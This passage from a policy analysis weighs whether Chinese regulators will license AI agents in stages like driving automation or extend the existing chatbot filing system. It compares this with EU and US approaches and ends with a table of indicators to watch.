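Chinese officials have done more on identity. Cao reports that the June 2026 connection standard has seven parts, including rules for identity codes and for agents' use of tools. According to Geopolitechs' translation, the registration platforms in the May policy would also let people look up who developed an agent, how it is deployed and which compliance certificates it has.

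An identity code resembles a number plate, but the police issue a normal plate only for a car whose model has product access. A code would not show that an agent is safe unless a regulator made passing a test a condition of getting one. A thousand copies of an agent could also run under one code, whereas a plate belongs to one car. Authorising and monitoring each instance, as the World Economic Forum calls for, would address this but would require many more registrations.

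### The forecast of more filing

The main rival forecast is that China will extend its chatbot filing system to agents. A provider would submit a list of its agent's tools and permissions along with the usual test results, and officials would add some tasks to the test questions. Once the agent passed, the provider could offer it to any number of people.

The authorities have good reasons to prefer this. It uses existing staff and procedures and can handle thousands of services, whereas the Level 3 pilot took more than two years to approve two cars. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* notes that earlier Chinese AI rules focused on requirements such as algorithm filing, security assessments, content governance and labelling.

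The Supreme People's Court has also extended internet law's notice-and-removal rule to generative AI. According to the court's newspaper, a provider could be liable even without a notice if it ignored an obvious infringement. A notice would come too late to help the restaurant owner or the user with the wrong hotel booking.

The AI companion rules of July 2026 show that the internet regulator can quickly affect products without first running a pilot like the one for driving automation. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew their user-made agents as the rules came in. The rules may not have been the only cause. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao cited a "product adjustment" and that one industry observer also mentioned the features'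 limited commercial prospects.

The best argument against this forecast is that filing tests what a model writes, while the internet regulator has named unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks of agents. Officials and standards bodies have started to address agents' actions. A major standards body published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In September 2026 the government issued version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discussed in connection with agents. But regulators could add tests of actions to the filing process without adopting staged permission.

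General assistants are much more likely to face extended filing and self-assessment than driving-style licences. Staged permission is plausible for medical agents and some payment agents, where regulators already issue licences. Geopolitechs expects a similar division, with certification, audits and recalls for sensitive uses, and mainly user authorisation, privacy protection and logging for office work. Either approach could apply to robots, because they pose dangers similar to those of driving but are generally not covered by an existing licence.

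### Whether Europe or the United States is closer

Utah's prescribing pilot is closer to conditional access than anything Chinese authorities appear to have done with software agents. But it covers only one licensed activity in one state, and federal law has no equivalent for agents in general.

The EU is closer to the later steps of the driving model, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses resemble a binding standard and a mandatory log. Medical software often also needs approval from an outside body. The Act also allows supervised trials in real conditions, which resemble a testing permit. It doesn't generally require providers to start with a few users and get permission to add more, so a provider could release a recruitment agent that meets the requirements across the whole EU at once.

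### Signs to watch for

Some developments would fit either forecast. Identity codes would be useful for both staged permission and filing, and so would the industry pact that ChinaTechNews reported in November 2026. The content of new rules would be more informative:

| Development | Sign of staged permission | Sign of extended filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First detailed rules for a sensitive sector | Named tasks, caps on users or sums, and expansion only after a review of results | Documents and a test before launch, with few limits afterwards |
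| New mandatory standards | Tests of what agents do in simulated shops or hospitals | More questions for the model to answer |
| Rules on logs | Fixed contents, a retention period and access for investigators | A general duty to keep records |
| Response to a serious incident | Authorities suspend one version everywhere and retest it | Authorities order the provider to block a prompt or remove a feature |
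| National AI legislation | The provider answers first for unauthorised actions | The user must prove fault, and providers act on notices |

The first detailed rules for medical or payment agents will be the most useful sign of whether the driving model will carry over, because regulators in those fields could require staged approval without waiting for a national AI law. If even they require only documents and a test, the model is unlikely to spread to general assistants.

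Agents may also follow the Level 2 driving model. Providers would then add a "confirm" button to every payment, and courts would treat the person who tapped it as having made the decision.
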